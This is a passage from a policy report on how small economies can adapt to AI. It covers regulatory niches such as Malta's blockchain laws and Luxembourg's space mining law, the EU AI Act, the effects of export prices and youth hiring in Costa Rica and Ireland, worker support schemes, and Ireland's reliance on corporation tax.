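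This demand may be mostly speculative. Buyers put up for resale more than half of the early .si names registered through Dynadot. Anguilla's minister says that .ai sales rose in September and that income should roughly double in 2027 as the registry adds names in other scripts. But resale of .ai names is weakening. Transactions on one payment service, Escrow.com, fell 82 percent in the third quarter, according to CircleID's *.com Domain Sales Reach Record $93.3 Million as .ai Volume Falls 82%*. Anguilla earns nothing directly from resales, but speculators who cannot sell a name are less likely to renew it. Buyers of .ai names pay for two years at a time, so a drop in renewals could take until 2028 to show up fully in the budget.

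The island pays most of this income into a sovereign wealth fund, which is sensible because the income depends on fashion. Few countries can expect similar luck, and the same income would matter much less in a larger economy. Anguilla earned $85 million in 2025, or over $5,000 for each resident. In the invented example economy, the same sum would be $17 per person, or about 0.03 percent of GDP.

### What happened in Malta and Luxembourg

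Malta, with about half a million people, tried to become the home of the blockchain industry. In July 2018 its parliament passed three laws that created a licence for companies dealing in virtual currencies, a digital innovation authority, and a voluntary scheme for the authority to certify software. Binance, then the largest cryptocurrency exchange, had already announced that it was moving to the island.

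In February 2020 Malta's financial regulator said publicly that Binance had no licence there. No large exchange won approval until Crypto.com did in 2021. In June that year the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, placed Malta under closer monitoring for a year. Its main concerns were company ownership records and tax crime, not the blockchain laws, but the monitoring was very bad publicity for a country trying to attract business through trust in its financial rules.

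From December 2024, a new EU law let a crypto company licensed in one member state serve customers in all of them. Several large exchanges chose to be licensed in Malta, whose regulator by then had six years of experience with the industry. In July 2025, the EU's securities authority found that the Maltese regulator had approved one company before resolving important questions. France, Italy and Austria called for central supervision of the biggest crypto firms, and the European Commission proposed it that December.

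Luxembourg's law of July 2017 was the first in Europe to let companies own minerals they extract in space. The government also bought shares in Planetary Resources, an American asteroid-mining start-up, and lost about €12 million when the company ran out of money in 2018. Nobody has yet mined anything in space for profit. The Japanese company ispace obtained an authorisation under the law, but its Luxembourg branch lost a small rover when the lander carrying it crashed on the Moon in June 2025.

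Even so, Luxembourg gained a research centre for space resources, run with the European Space Agency, and several foreign companies opened offices there. The country already had engineers, investors and a major satellite operator, SES, founded in 1985. The law promoted an industry that Luxembourg had been building for three decades, whereas Malta wrote its rules before it had the supervisors or the companies. A state considering an AI niche would probably do better to build on existing skills in medicine, shipping or insurance than to try to be first.

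### What the EU leaves to its members

EU members have less freedom to write distinctive rules. The EU's AI Act applies directly in every member state and sets common requirements for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring and medical devices. A member cannot waive these requirements to attract a company, and it generally cannot add stricter product rules. Ireland could change its law on who may prescribe medicines, but it could not exempt an AI prescriber from the EU's rules on medical devices.

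An EU member also cannot offer frontier developers friendlier supervision, because the Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose models itself and can fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. In data protection, by contrast, a company deals mainly with the regulator in the country of its European headquarters. Ireland hosts many of these headquarters, and other national regulators have accused its data protection commission of being too lenient. In 2021 they forced it to raise a proposed fine on WhatsApp from at most €50 million to €225 million.

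Ireland does have its own exemption under Protocol 21 to the EU treaties, which lets it stay out of EU measures on justice, policing and migration unless it chooses to join. In the AI Act, this exemption covers only a few rules on law enforcement's use of live facial recognition in public places, biometric categorisation of people, predictions that someone will commit a crime, and biometric identification from recordings. Even for these rules, it applies only where Ireland is outside the related EU rules on police and judicial cooperation. It gives Irish hospitals, banks and AI companies no relief, so it cannot support a commercial niche.

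Members can still compete on how well they apply the common rules. The Act requires each to take part in at least one regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme in which companies test a system before selling it. A company that follows the agreed plan in good faith avoids administrative fines under the Act, though it remains liable for any damage. It also receives a report that can speed up its approval. Certificates from an accredited testing body are valid across the EU, so a body in Tallinn can serve a manufacturer in Munich. The market for this testing is limited because companies can assess most sensitive uses themselves. Outside testing is mandatory mainly for certain biometric systems and products such as medical devices.

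Small states outside the EU have more freedom to regulate AI at home, but their exporters must still follow the EU AI Act when they sell AI in the EU. A niche based on weaker standards would therefore help them least in the EU, which is the closest market for many of them.

### Objections to regulatory niches

Critics fear a race to the bottom. In the tax example above, the small state's choice cost its neighbour six times what it gained, and with AI the harm to others could include injuries or cyberattacks as well as lost revenue. Supporters reply that a niche can also depend on strict rules, as Singapore's testing work does, and that somebody has to try new uses first. Both points have merit, which suggests that states should mainly make legal room for uses whose risks stay within their borders. Utah's acne pilot mainly puts consenting patients in Utah at risk, and a physician can stop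 it. A state's partners would be right to object if it offered legal cover for testing dangerous cyber tools, because most of the risk would fall on people elsewhere.

The best-supported objection to this strategy is that competitors can easily copy it. The United States passed a space mining law two years before Luxembourg, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan followed by 2021. Texas opened an AI sandbox in 2026 that lets companies test for up to 36 months, three times the length of Nolla's contract with Utah. Light regulation is no longer distinctive either, since 35 countries endorsed pro-growth policy in the AI Opportunity Statement. Competitors can copy a statute in months, but they will need years to train examiners or collect a record of thousands of supervised cases, so a government should spend most of its money on building that expertise and record.

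A bad licensee can also damage companies that had nothing to do with the scheme. If foreign buyers stopped trusting the example economy's certificates, they might start to doubt its banks and auditors too. The country exports $50 billion a year of services that depend partly on trust. The regulator needs the power to refuse applicants, and its budget should not depend on how many it approves.

### Signs that a niche is failing

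The clearest warning that a licensing scheme is failing is licences with no activity behind them. Suppose the example economy sets up an authority with 60 staff at a cost of $7.2 million a year, and it issues 100 licences. If only 15 of the licensed companies have real operations, each with 20 local employees who pay $25,000 a year in tax, the country collects $7.5 million a year. The scheme barely covers its costs, and it loses money if some of those employees would have found other local jobs anyway. The authority should therefore publish the number of licensees with staff, customers and tax payments alongside the number of licences.

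A regulator that never rejects an applicant is probably not examining them, and one that gets most of its fees from a single company will find that company hard to discipline. If officials extend temporary permissions year after year without publishing results, those permissions have in effect become permanent exemptions. A pilot should end automatically unless an independent evaluator recommends continuing it.

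Foreign regulators are the best outside judges of a testing scheme, which is working if they accept its certificates in place of their own tests. Officials can ask certified companies each year how many tests they had to repeat abroad. If the number has not fallen after three years, the government should close the scheme and move its examiners to work that hospitals and banks at home need.

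## Helping exporters and workers adjust

A scheme for testing AI might employ a few hundred people, but about 250,000 people in the invented example economy, a tenth of its workforce, depend on exporting services that AI can do. That figure comes from dividing the $30 billion of value these exports add each year by an assumed $120,000 per worker. These people work for software firms, payroll centres, translation agencies and call centres, many of which will have to change what they sell or employ fewer people.

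### Falling prices and a smaller domestic share

When AI halves the hours a job takes, customers ask for a discount at the next renewal. A supplier that refuses can lose the contract to a rival that has already cut its price. Some customers stop buying because AI lets their own staff do the work. A supplier that keeps its customers has to pay for the AI, so money that used to go to local wages now goes to a foreign developer or cloud company.

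Businesses appear to be automating work they often outsource. Anthropic (2026) analysed a million requests from business customers using its Claude models through their own software. Office and administrative tasks, such as processing documents and answering email, rose from 10 percent of these requests in August 2025 to 13 percent in November. The data comes from one developer and doesn't show who did the work before, so it is only weak evidence of how much work outsourcing companies are losing.

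The harm from a price fall depends on how much more customers buy at the lower price, which economists call the price elasticity of demand. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 1 percent price cut raises the quantity sold by about half a percent. If the elasticity is constant,

new revenue = old revenue × (new price ÷ old price)^(1 − elasticity)

Suppose AI cuts the price of the example economy's $50 billion of AI-exposed exports by 40 percent. At present, 60 percent of that revenue is domestic value added. The last column of the table shows the case where this share drops to 45 percent because exporters pay more to foreign AI suppliers.

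| Elasticity | Quantity sold | Revenue | Value added at 60 percent | Value added at 45 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Up 29 percent | $38.7 billion | $23.2 billion | $17.4 billion |
| 1 | Up 67 percent | $50 billion | $30 billion | $22.5 billion |
| 1.5 | Up 115 percent | $64.5 billion | $38.7 billion | $29 billion |

If the elasticity of demand is 1.5, exporters sell more than twice as much work and the trade statistics show a boom, yet the country earns $1 billion less than before. A job that used to sell for $100 and bring $60 into the country now sells for $60, of which only $27 stays. To earn as much as before, the country must sell 2.2 times as many jobs, which requires an elasticity of nearly 1.6. Elastic demand alone may therefore not protect income.

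At an elasticity of 0.5, the loss is $12.6 billion, or 5 percent of GDP, although cheaper imported services would offset some of it. The loss would be larger if customers took work in-house. If a fifth of foreign buyers left regardless of price, value added would be about $23 billion even at an elasticity of 1.5.

The table assumes that the country keeps its share of the world market. An exporter that adopts AI before its rivals can take their customers and grow much faster than world demand until those rivals catch up. An exporter that adopts late has to accept the lower price without having lowered its costs.

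Governments can do little about world prices, but they can influence the domestic share. At an elasticity of 1, each five percentage points added to that share is worth $2.5 billion a year. Exporters can keep more by using cheap or open-weight models for routine work and paying for the best models only where customers notice the difference. They can also own the software and the customer relationship, so they can sell a finished service at a price they set instead of selling hours of labour. Small firms may need help with both, such as engineers shared across an industry or a joint contract for model access.

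None of this helps much when the exporter is a multinational's in-house office. The parent company usually pays such an office its costs plus a fixed margin. An office with 1,000 staff earning $40,000 each, $10 million of other costs and a margin of 8 percent exports $54 million of services a year. If AI lets 700 people do the same work and the licences cost $3 million a year, exports drop to $44.3 million. The host country loses 18 percent of the exports and 30 percent of the wages, while the parent gets the same service for less. The host gains only if the parent sends the office more or better work.

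### Costa Rica and the software exporters

Costa Rica hosts many offices of this kind. Knowledge-intensive work supplied 58 percent of its services exports and had grown by about 10 percent a year over five years, according to ANP's press release *Costa Rica Accelerates Its Rise in the Global Services Economy*. But in July 2026, companies in the country's free zones, where exporters pay less tax, employed 200,203 people, 1.1 percent fewer than a year earlier. This was the first yearly fall in seven years, according to social security records cited in The Tico Times' *Costa Rica Free Zones Lose Jobs for First Time in Seven Years*. Business services lost 3,034 of their 99,517 jobs, while the rest of the free zones gained about 800.

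A 3 percent fall in the most exposed sector is consistent with an early effect of AI, but there are other explanations. Q Costa Rica (2026) reported that about 3,000 workers had left after cuts at Intel, Amazon and other multinationals. Analysts at a Costa Rican university blamed global restructuring, financial losses and relocation as well as AI. Intel, for instance, was moving chip assembly and testing to Asia. The Costa Rican currency rose by more than a quarter against the dollar between 2022 and 2025, which made local staff more expensive for American companies.

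Foreign investment in Costa Rica reached $5.1 billion, but 84 percent of it was reinvested earnings, and multinationals added only 3,259 jobs, their weakest result in years (Palacios 2026, *Costa Rica faces its own FDI paradox amid record figures*). A government that judges its export sector by investment could miss a fall in employment until it is well under way.

Companies at a June industry forum in Costa Rica described redesigning their processes and training staff for more advanced work, according to CINDE's *AI redefines the skills demanded by multinationals with global services operations* (2026). CINDE is the country's investment promotion agency, so it has an incentive to sound optimistic. The number of staff who move into that advanced work would be better evidence.

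The Philippines, a much larger country with about 115 million people, had around 1.8 million outsourcing workers and $38 billion in outsourcing revenue in 2024. Its industry association forecast that both would grow about 5 percent in 2025. The industry's customers had not left in large numbers by then, but the forecast predates the more capable AI agents of 2026.

Software provides the best evidence that demand can be elastic. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that programmers uploaded 78 percent more batches of code to the sharing site GitHub in early 2026 than a year before. US employment of software developers rose 8.5 percent in 2025 to a record of about 2.2 million, and in March 2026 was still about 4 percent higher than a year earlier. Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools, suggests that cheaper software is leading organisations to build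 more of it, but says the full effect on jobs is not yet clear.

These figures are less reassuring for a country that exports software. Uploads measure activity, which can grow even if sales don't. And the new jobs are in the United States, where many of the exporters' customers are. If American companies use AI to write more software with their own developers, American employment can rise while contractors in Dublin or San José lose work.

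### Young workers in Ireland

Ireland's Department of Finance has the most detailed jobs figures of any small state. It groups sectors by the risk AI poses to their jobs, with technology and finance in the high-risk group. Hrynczuk compared average employment in the year to March 2026 with that in the year to March 2024.

| Sector's risk from AI | Change in employment, all ages | Change, ages 15–29 |
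|---|---|---|
| High | 1.5 percent | −4.3 percent |
| Medium | 6.6 percent | 7.3 percent |
| Low | 5.0 percent | 5.2 percent |
| Whole economy | 4.5 percent | 2.4 percent |

Young people did slightly better than average in low-risk and medium-risk sectors, so Irish employers had not stopped hiring them in general. Their losses were in high-risk sectors, with the largest in information and communication. By early 2026 that sector employed 37.5 percent fewer people under 30 than in early 2023, but 8 percent more people aged 30 to 59. Total employment in the sector fell by less than 2 percent.

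Companies could have produced these figures without dismissing many young workers. Suppose a company's young staff are spread evenly between the ages of 22 and 29. If it hires nobody for three years, three eighths of them, or 37.5 percent, turn 30 and join the older group. Irish companies did hire some graduates, and some young staff left, so the match between this example and the Irish figures is partly luck. But a steep fall in entry-level hiring would explain both the smaller young group and the larger older one. The people harmed would mostly be graduates whom nobody hired, who are not counted in redundancy statistics.

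The evidence that AI caused this is suggestive but weak. The comparison starts in 2023, when interest rates were rising and technology companies had begun cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Those changes would also have hurt new applicants in the technology sector most. The estimates have also shifted. In February 2026, Reuters reported the department's finding that between 2023 and 2025 at-risk employment had grown by about 4 percent and youth employment in those sectors had fallen by 1 percent. Three months later, the department put the growth at 1.5 percent and the fall at 4.3 percent. Either conditions worsened quickly or the numbers depend heavily on the dates chosen. Hrynczuk calls them "early signals, not final conclusions".

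Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025) used a stronger method on American payroll records, accounting for shocks that hit a whole company. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations still fell by 13 percent relative to less exposed ones. This makes AI a more plausible cause in Ireland, where the department has not yet made comparisons within companies.

In Denmark, by contrast, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked a survey of 25,000 workers in exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours, and ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent in the two years after ChatGPT's release. The study mostly followed people who already had jobs, so it could miss a fall in graduate hiring, and its data end in 2024, before AI agents could finish long tasks. Together, the studies suggest that AI reduces the hiring of beginners before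 it reduces the pay of experienced staff, so a government that waits for average wages to fall will act late.

Young people in Ireland have already reacted by turning away from computing degrees. In 2026, 3,265 university applicants made one their first choice, down from 4,067 in 2023, although total applications rose by 14 percent. The shift may spare some of them a difficult job search, but it could leave companies short of experienced engineers in the 2030s. Meanwhile, the Anglo-Celt's *Ireland ranks 2nd in EU for AI skills and jobs* reports that Ireland is creating AI jobs at two to three times the pace of other EU countries. Those jobs may go mostly to experienced people, so they won't necessarily replace entry-level ones.

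### Whether small rich states adopt faster

Microsoft estimates that 63.4 percent of people aged 15 to 64 in Singapore used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, as did 48.6 percent in Norway, 48.4 percent in Ireland and 43.0 percent in New Zealand, compared with 31.3 percent in the United States. Five of the ten economies with the highest shares have fewer than 10 million people. Microsoft bases these estimates on activity on its own products, adjusted for its market share and for internet access in each country.

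Being small and rich does not guarantee a high rank. Denmark came 22nd with 31.2 percent, and neither Finland nor Estonia, with its long record of digital government, was in the top 25. Small states are also not pulling further ahead. The nine in the top 25 gained an average of 2.8 percentage points compared with the second half of 2025, the same as rich countries as a whole. Singapore had reached 64.3 percent by the second quarter, according to the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026).

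Anthropic's index divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population. Singapore scored 4.6 in 2025, meaning its people used Claude 4.6 times as much as its working-age population would predict. Denmark scored 2.1 that November, which is strong, but it looks ordinary in Microsoft's data. Neither ranking is reliable on its own, because Claude users do a lot of programming and many Danes who don't use Claude may use ChatGPT.

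Anthropic also finds that a country with 1 percent higher GDP per head uses Claude about 0.7 percent more per head. *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026) recalculated this by income group, leaving out the Seychelles, whose extreme figure probably reflects foreigners routing traffic through the islands. Income then explained only about 17 percent of the differences in use among middle-income countries. This is encouraging for poorer small states because it suggests that schooling, internet access or language may matter more than income. The paper also disputes Anthropic's view that gaps between countries are stable, since median use grew by 26 percent in high-income countries between August and November 2025 but by only 14 percent in middle-income ones.

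Neither index measures income from AI. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that Microsoft's data do not record how much time people spend on AI, and that some countries get a regional average instead of their own estimate. Only 46 percent of conversations on Anthropic's consumer service are for work, compared with 74 percent of requests from its business customers, so a high score may partly reflect personal uses such as homework and holiday planning. Ireland ranks fourth in Microsoft's table but has fewer young technology workers than in 2023, while the United States ranks 21st but has more developers than ever. A country can top the usage table without earning more if its exporters have to pass all the savings from AI on to customers.

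High AI usage can also hide slow change inside companies. In Microsoft's 2026 survey, 66 percent of AI users in Singapore said they were producing work they could not have done a year earlier, but only 24 percent thought their leaders clearly agreed on an AI strategy, according to Xinhua's *Singapore workers among world's most active AI users* (2026). Statisticians could measure AI's effect on income more directly by linking companies' AI spending to their tax and payroll records, then comparing value added per worker in companies that adopted AI early and late.

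### Training in Singapore

The small European states that Katzenstein studied compensated people who lost from open markets. Singapore, Denmark and Estonia now rely on different forms of help, and they have published much more about who takes part than about whether the help works.

Singapore puts most of its effort into training and adoption. Its Economic Strategy Review, whose committees consulted more than 7,700 people, recommended better support for career changes and more opportunities for lifelong learning, according to TechNode Global. Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong said leading companies would act as "pathfinders" and smaller ones would get shared platforms. The government said it would study the proposals before turning them into programmes. The separate National AI Impact Programme, announced in 2026, aims over three years to help 10,000 companies and 100,000 workers use AI.

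Singapore runs its training through SkillsFuture, which gives citizens credits to spend on approved courses. Singaporeans aged 40 and over received an extra S$4,000 (about US$3,100) in 2024, and roughly 555,000 people took part in state-supported training that year. That is a high number for a country of about 6 million, but it does not show how many changed jobs or earned more as a result. In an interview published as Istana's *AI, the Challenge of Mass Prosperity, and Global Disorder* (2026), President Tharman Shanmugaratnam said that retraining now had to reach a large middle layer of white-collar workers. He admitted that "it's not obvious that we are going to succeed" in spreading the gains from AI.

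International evidence supports his caution. David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber (2018) reviewed more than 200 evaluations of employment programmes. On average, training had little effect on employment in its first year and larger effects after two or more. People who retrain therefore need something to live on in the meantime. Since April 2025 Singapore has paid people who lose their jobs up to S$6,000 over six months if they had earned no more than S$5,000 a month. That limit excludes many of the white-collar workers Tharman had in mind.

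### Income support in Denmark

Denmark makes it relatively easy for companies to hire and dismiss staff. Workers who join an unemployment insurance fund can receive up to 90 percent of their former pay for up to two years if they lose their jobs, while job centres help them look for work or train. The idea, known as flexicurity, is that workers will accept quick change if their income is protected. It suits an AI transition well in principle, because nobody has to predict which jobs will disappear.

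The weak point of the Danish system is its cap on benefits, about 21,000 kroner (US$3,300) a month. A cleaner may keep most of their income, but a programmer who earned 60,000 kroner gets about a third of it. AI threatens many jobs in the programmer's pay range, so a state that copies the system should either raise the cap for the first few months or encourage people to buy top-up insurance, as many Danes do.

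Denmark also covers some people who have never had a job. Graduates who join a fund soon after finishing their studies can claim a reduced benefit for up to a year. Ireland's newer pay-related benefit, introduced in March 2025, depends on past social insurance contributions, so it does little for the graduates whom technology companies have stopped hiring. Paying graduates may lead some to wait longer before taking a job outside their field, which is why Denmark has shortened the benefit period and cut the rate.

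Denmark's system faced its hardest tests before AI, so its record doesn't prove that it can handle a rapid fall in demand for office work. It has coped with many job changes in most years, but mainly when other employers were hiring. If AI reduced vacancies across many occupations at once, benefits would protect households but wouldn't lead many people to new work.

### AI in Estonian schools

Estonia has started with schools. Its national AI Leap programme began in September 2025 and aimed to give AI tools and training to 20,000 pupils aged 16 and 17 and 3,000 teachers in its first year, with vocational schools to follow. The name recalls Tiger Leap, which brought computers and the internet to Estonian schools in the late 1990s. The first tools came through a deal with OpenAI, so the programme adds to Estonia's reliance on foreign models, which an exposure account should record.

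Giving pupils access to AI could harm their learning if nothing else is done. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school pupils in Turkey. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did much better than the control group on practice problems, but 17 percent worse on a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. Estonia's emphasis on training teachers is therefore sensible, and exams taken without AI would be the best test of its programme.

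AI Leap will not help exporters soon, even if it succeeds. A pupil who was 16 in 2025 will probably enter skilled work between 2028 and 2032, when today's tools will be out of date. The programme is most useful if it teaches pupils to check AI's work and to learn without it. It does not help people already in work, such as a 45-year-old accountant whose employer is closing an office now.

### Temporary and permanent shocks

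Governments have to decide what support to offer before they know how long a shock will last. In the middle row of the export table, value added falls by a quarter. If jobs fell in proportion, about 62,500 of the 250,000 people who work for exporters in the example economy would need other work. The example assumes they earn $70,000 on average.

A short-time work scheme would let companies cut everyone's hours while the state paid 60 percent of the wages for the lost hours, at a cost of $2.6 billion a year. Paying dismissed staff half their old wages for a year, plus $10,000 each for training, would cost $2.8 billion. Either option would cost 3.5 to 4 percent of tax revenue in the first year, not counting any tax revenue the state loses.

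Short-time work is better if orders return after a year, as they might after a collapse in AI investment, because companies keep their trained teams and returning customers deal with the same people. If AI has permanently lowered the price, the subsidy costs $2.6 billion every year while workers wait for hours that will not return. Four years would cost $10.5 billion, nearly four times as much as the year of income support and training. The scheme should therefore have a fixed end date and require companies to pay a growing share of the cost.

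Loans and tax deferrals for exporters also suit temporary shocks, including a loss of access to foreign models. After a permanent fall in prices, they can leave a company with more debt and a smaller business. Money for permanent change should go to companies developing new services and to workers, wherever they move. Pension rights and health cover that workers keep when they change jobs also help.

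Wage insurance is one of the more promising measures for a permanent shock. It tops up the pay of people who take a worse-paid job, which makes it easier to accept one quickly. If the 62,500 workers moved to jobs paying $55,000 and the state covered half of the pay gap for two years, the policy would cost about $0.9 billion. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive (2024) found that an American scheme for older workers who had lost jobs to foreign trade raised employment and roughly paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower benefit payments. That scheme worked where other jobs existed, so wage insurance would help less if AI reduced hiring everywhere.

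The cost of adjustment depends on the speed of change as well as its size. If a tenth of the example economy's 2.6 million workers change jobs in a normal year, that is 260,000 moves. Spread over five years, the export losses would add 12,500 moves a year, or about 5 percent. If they all came in one year, they would add about 24 percent, and many people would compete for the same vacancies. The IMF's model of Ireland leaves out this difficulty.

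### Early signs to watch

Contract prices are the best guide to whether a shock is permanent. If the price per job falls while the number of jobs holds steady or rises, AI is probably making the work cheaper for good. If prices and orders both fall, including for services that AI cannot yet do, customers are probably cutting their budgets, and short-time work is the better response. A statistics office can ask 50 large exporters each quarter for the prices of their renewed and new contracts, and why any customers left. Several customers taking their work in-house in the same quarter would be a serious warning.

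The domestic share needs its own indicator, because revenue can rise while income falls. In the EU, companies' value-added tax returns already include the digital services they buy from abroad. A tax authority could compare those purchases with exporters' sales every quarter. If the foreign share of the example economy's export revenue rose from 40 to 45 percent and that revenue stayed the same, the economy would lose $2.5 billion of value added a year.

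For jobs, the most useful figure is the number of people under 25 each sector hires each month. Ireland's tax authority has collected payroll data at every payday since 2019, so it could count first-time hires much sooner and more accurately than a household survey. Officials should count new hires separately from existing staff, because employment can look stable long after recruitment has stopped if existing staff stay in their jobs as they age.

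Governments should judge their programmes by how participants are doing a year later. A training scheme is failing if most of its graduates are back in the same exposed occupation or earn no more than applicants who did not get a place. If places are scarce, allocating them by lottery makes this comparison fair at almost no cost. Help for exporters is failing if companies use the subsidy to adopt AI tools but keep selling the same hours of work at a price that falls each year.

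## Insuring the public finances

Income support and training for displaced export workers would cost the hypothetical economy $2.8 billion in the first year. The government might have to find that money just as its largest corporate taxpayers stopped making profits. Few rich countries depend as heavily on the profits of a handful of foreign companies as Ireland does, so its budget is a good place to study this risk.

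### Why Ireland taxes American technology profits

Ireland has taxed trading profits at 12.5 percent since 2003, well below the rate in most of western Europe, and companies there can sell across the EU without tariffs. Both advantages attracted American technology and drug companies. Il Sole 24 Ore notes that these companies have placed operations and intellectual property in Ireland. The location of intellectual property (rights to code, patents and brands) largely determines which country taxes the profit. Around 2015, rich countries tightened their rules so that companies had to book profits where they had real operations. Many groups then moved these rights from tax havens to Ireland, where they already employed thousands of people.

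Suppose a German company pays an American group €100 for a year's use of its software. The group's Irish subsidiary owns the European rights and spends €40 on data centres, support and research, so it books a profit of €60. At the 15 percent minimum rate for very large groups, Ireland collects €9. The group could move the rights to its American parent without closing any Irish offices. If the parent then charged the subsidiary €50 to use them, the Irish profit would fall to €10 and the tax to €1.50.

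Ireland's corporation tax raised €11.8 billion in 2020. The estimate for 2026 was €34.1 billion, or 31 percent of all tax revenue, according to eolas Magazine. American accounting rules and an EU law now require many multinationals to publish what they pay, so the public can see where much of this money comes from. In 2025 the drug company Eli Lilly paid about €5.8 billion, or 18 percent of the total, according to the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council's *Pre-Budget 2027 Statement* (2026). Microsoft paid about 17 percent over its last two financial years. Eli Lilly, Microsoft and Apple together probably paid almost half of the 2025 total.

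These shares differ from Cronin's estimate for 2024, in which the third-largest company paid only 6 percent of corporation tax. Either the mix changed within a year or the estimate was off. Eli Lilly's large tax payments give Ireland some protection, since demand for its diabetes and weight-loss drugs has little to do with AI investment. A fall in technology profits would still threaten the roughly 30 percent of corporation tax that Microsoft and Apple alone pay.

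### A surplus that depends on a few companies

The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council, the country's fiscal watchdog, removes excess corporation tax from the budget to see what would be left. Its *Fiscal Assessment Report* (June 2026) uses the Department of Finance's estimates of the excess.

| € billion | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast surplus | 8.7 | 6.2 | 5.8 |
| Excess corporation tax | 20.0 | 23.0 | 26.7 |
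| Balance without the excess | −11.3 | −16.8 | −20.9 |

Nobody can observe how much tax Ireland would collect without its unusual position, so the excess could be several billion euros higher or lower than estimated. The trend is more reliable than the level, and the deficit without the excess nearly doubles in four years even though the forecast assumes unemployment of around 5 percent and no recession. In August the council revised the 2026 figures slightly for the better, to a surplus of €9.0 billion, or a deficit of €11.0 billion without the excess.

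Budget 2027, presented on 6 October, raised public spending to a record and cut taxes for people on lower and middle incomes, according to The Irish Times' *Budget 2027* (2026). The council responded that the government planned to spend about €6 of every €7 it collected in corporation tax, and that net spending (spending adjusted for tax changes) could grow 9 percent in 2026 (The Irish Times' *Budget puts public finances on worse trajectory, watchdog warns* (2026)). By December the council was accusing ministers of "Jenga budgeting", after the game in which players build a tower higher by weakening its base.

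Receipts have meanwhile beaten expectations. In September the department said they would exceed its €35.3 billion projection for the year by "a wide margin" (The Irish Times, *Ireland’s corporate tax cake gets bigger*, 2026). Companies then paid a record €10.8 billion in November, nearly a third of that projection, because technology earnings were strong and the new top-up to 15 percent had begun to bring in money (The Irish Times, *Corporate tax surges to €10.8bn as new top-up rate feeds through*, 2026). The government had presented Budget 2027 about eight weeks before the November figure came out.

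Some of the new money will not recur. The finance minister expects the top-up tax to raise €5 billion in 2027 but only about €3 billion a year in the longer term (The Irish Times, *OECD 'top-up' corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year*, 2026). If the government committed the whole €5 billion to salaries, it would have to find about €2 billion a year elsewhere. Monthly receipts can also mislead. September's receipts jumped to €4.9 billion because multinationals paid early, and the department had to lower its forecast for the following months (McNally, *Corporation tax receipts jump to €4.9bn in September as multinationals pay early*, 2026).

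### The department's stress test

In December 2025, Ireland's Department of Finance projected that if corporation tax receipts fell back to their 2020 level of €11.8 billion, the country would face an "immediate and rapidly expanding deficit" reaching nearly €30 billion by 2030, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Ireland Warns of Large Deficit if Corporate Tax Receipts Shrink* (2025).

The council's later forecasts lead to a similar result. They imply corporation tax receipts of roughly €45 billion in 2030, so a fall to €11.8 billion would remove about €33 billion of revenue. That would turn the forecast surplus of €5.8 billion into a deficit of about €27 billion, before any interest on the extra debt. A €30 billion deficit would be almost 7 percent of Ireland's forecast national income that year.

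A fall of about two thirds would only undo growth since 2020. Ireland's total tax revenue fell by about 30 percent between 2007 and 2009, when a property boom collapsed, and by the end of 2010 the country needed a rescue loan from the EU and the IMF. The council's chairman, Seamus Coffey, told a parliamentary committee in June 2026 that reliance on corporation tax resembled the earlier reliance on a single sector (The Irish Times' *‘Clear echoes’ of Celtic Tiger in Government’s reliance on corporation tax* (2026)).

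The comparison is limited because the property crash destroyed Irish jobs and household wealth, while a fall in Microsoft's Irish profits would mostly reduce the income of American shareholders. The government could borrow to keep hospitals open while most of the domestic economy carried on. But a bust that led to redundancies would also reduce revenue from income tax and value-added tax.

### What AI success could do to the tax base

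An AI bust would cut technology companies' profits and the tax Ireland collects on them. If AI succeeds, tax receipts could grow, become more concentrated or move to another country. A government has to prepare for each of these outcomes.

Coffey said in February that receipts could pass €40 billion by 2030, according to The Irish Times' *Government plans to spend almost 90% of corporate tax windfall, says Ifac* (2026). That would make saving easier but also increase pressure to spend. If AI let one or two companies take customers from the rest, more of the revenue would come from fewer companies. The council already traces Irish receipts to "a few highly profitable products and services", so the failure of one product could damage the budget.

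Success could also move profits abroad. In the earlier example, the Irish subsidiary earned €60 on each German customer. If it adds AI to the software but must pay its American parent or an outside developer €30 per customer for the model, its profit falls to €30 and Ireland's tax to €4.50, even though the group as a whole earns more. Since 2026 the United States has taxed American companies at about 14 percent on foreign profits from rights they hold at home. That is slightly less than Ireland's 15 percent, so they have little tax reason to place new AI rights in Ireland.

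Investment can also reduce tax for a while. Irish law lets companies deduct the cost of machinery over eight years. A subsidiary that spent €8 billion on servers could deduct €1 billion a year, saving €125 million annually at the 12.5 percent rate. If the servers earned good profits, Ireland would collect more tax on those profits than it had lost through the deductions. If the investment failed, the deductions would lower tax on the company's other Irish profits while a bust was also reducing those profits.

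### How governments save

Ireland created two savings funds in 2024, partly to keep ministers from spending some of its corporation tax revenue. Norway and Singapore have had savings rules for much longer.

| Fund | What the government pays in | What it can take out |
|---|---|---|
| Future Ireland Fund | 0.8 percent of GDP a year until 2035 | Nothing before 2041 |
| Ireland's Infrastructure, Climate and Nature Fund | €2 billion a year from 2025 to 2030 | Up to a quarter of the fund a year in a downturn, to protect public investment, and some money for climate and nature projects |
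| Norway's Government Pension Fund Global | All the state's net income from oil and gas | About 3 percent of the fund's value a year on average, and more in a recession |
| Singapore's reserves | Past surpluses, land-sale proceeds and the returns it does not spend | Up to half of expected long-term returns each year, and more only if the president agrees |

Norway's rule protects the budget because the fund grows whenever oil income rises and everyday spending never comes to depend on that income. Ireland's payments follow GDP, so a record year for corporation tax adds almost nothing to them, and the rest of the windfall goes into the ordinary budget. Singapore has no such windfall, but its rule limits what each government can spend from its predecessors' savings. Investment returns still supply about a fifth of government revenue. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the president approved larger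 withdrawals, and the government drew about S$40 billion from past reserves.

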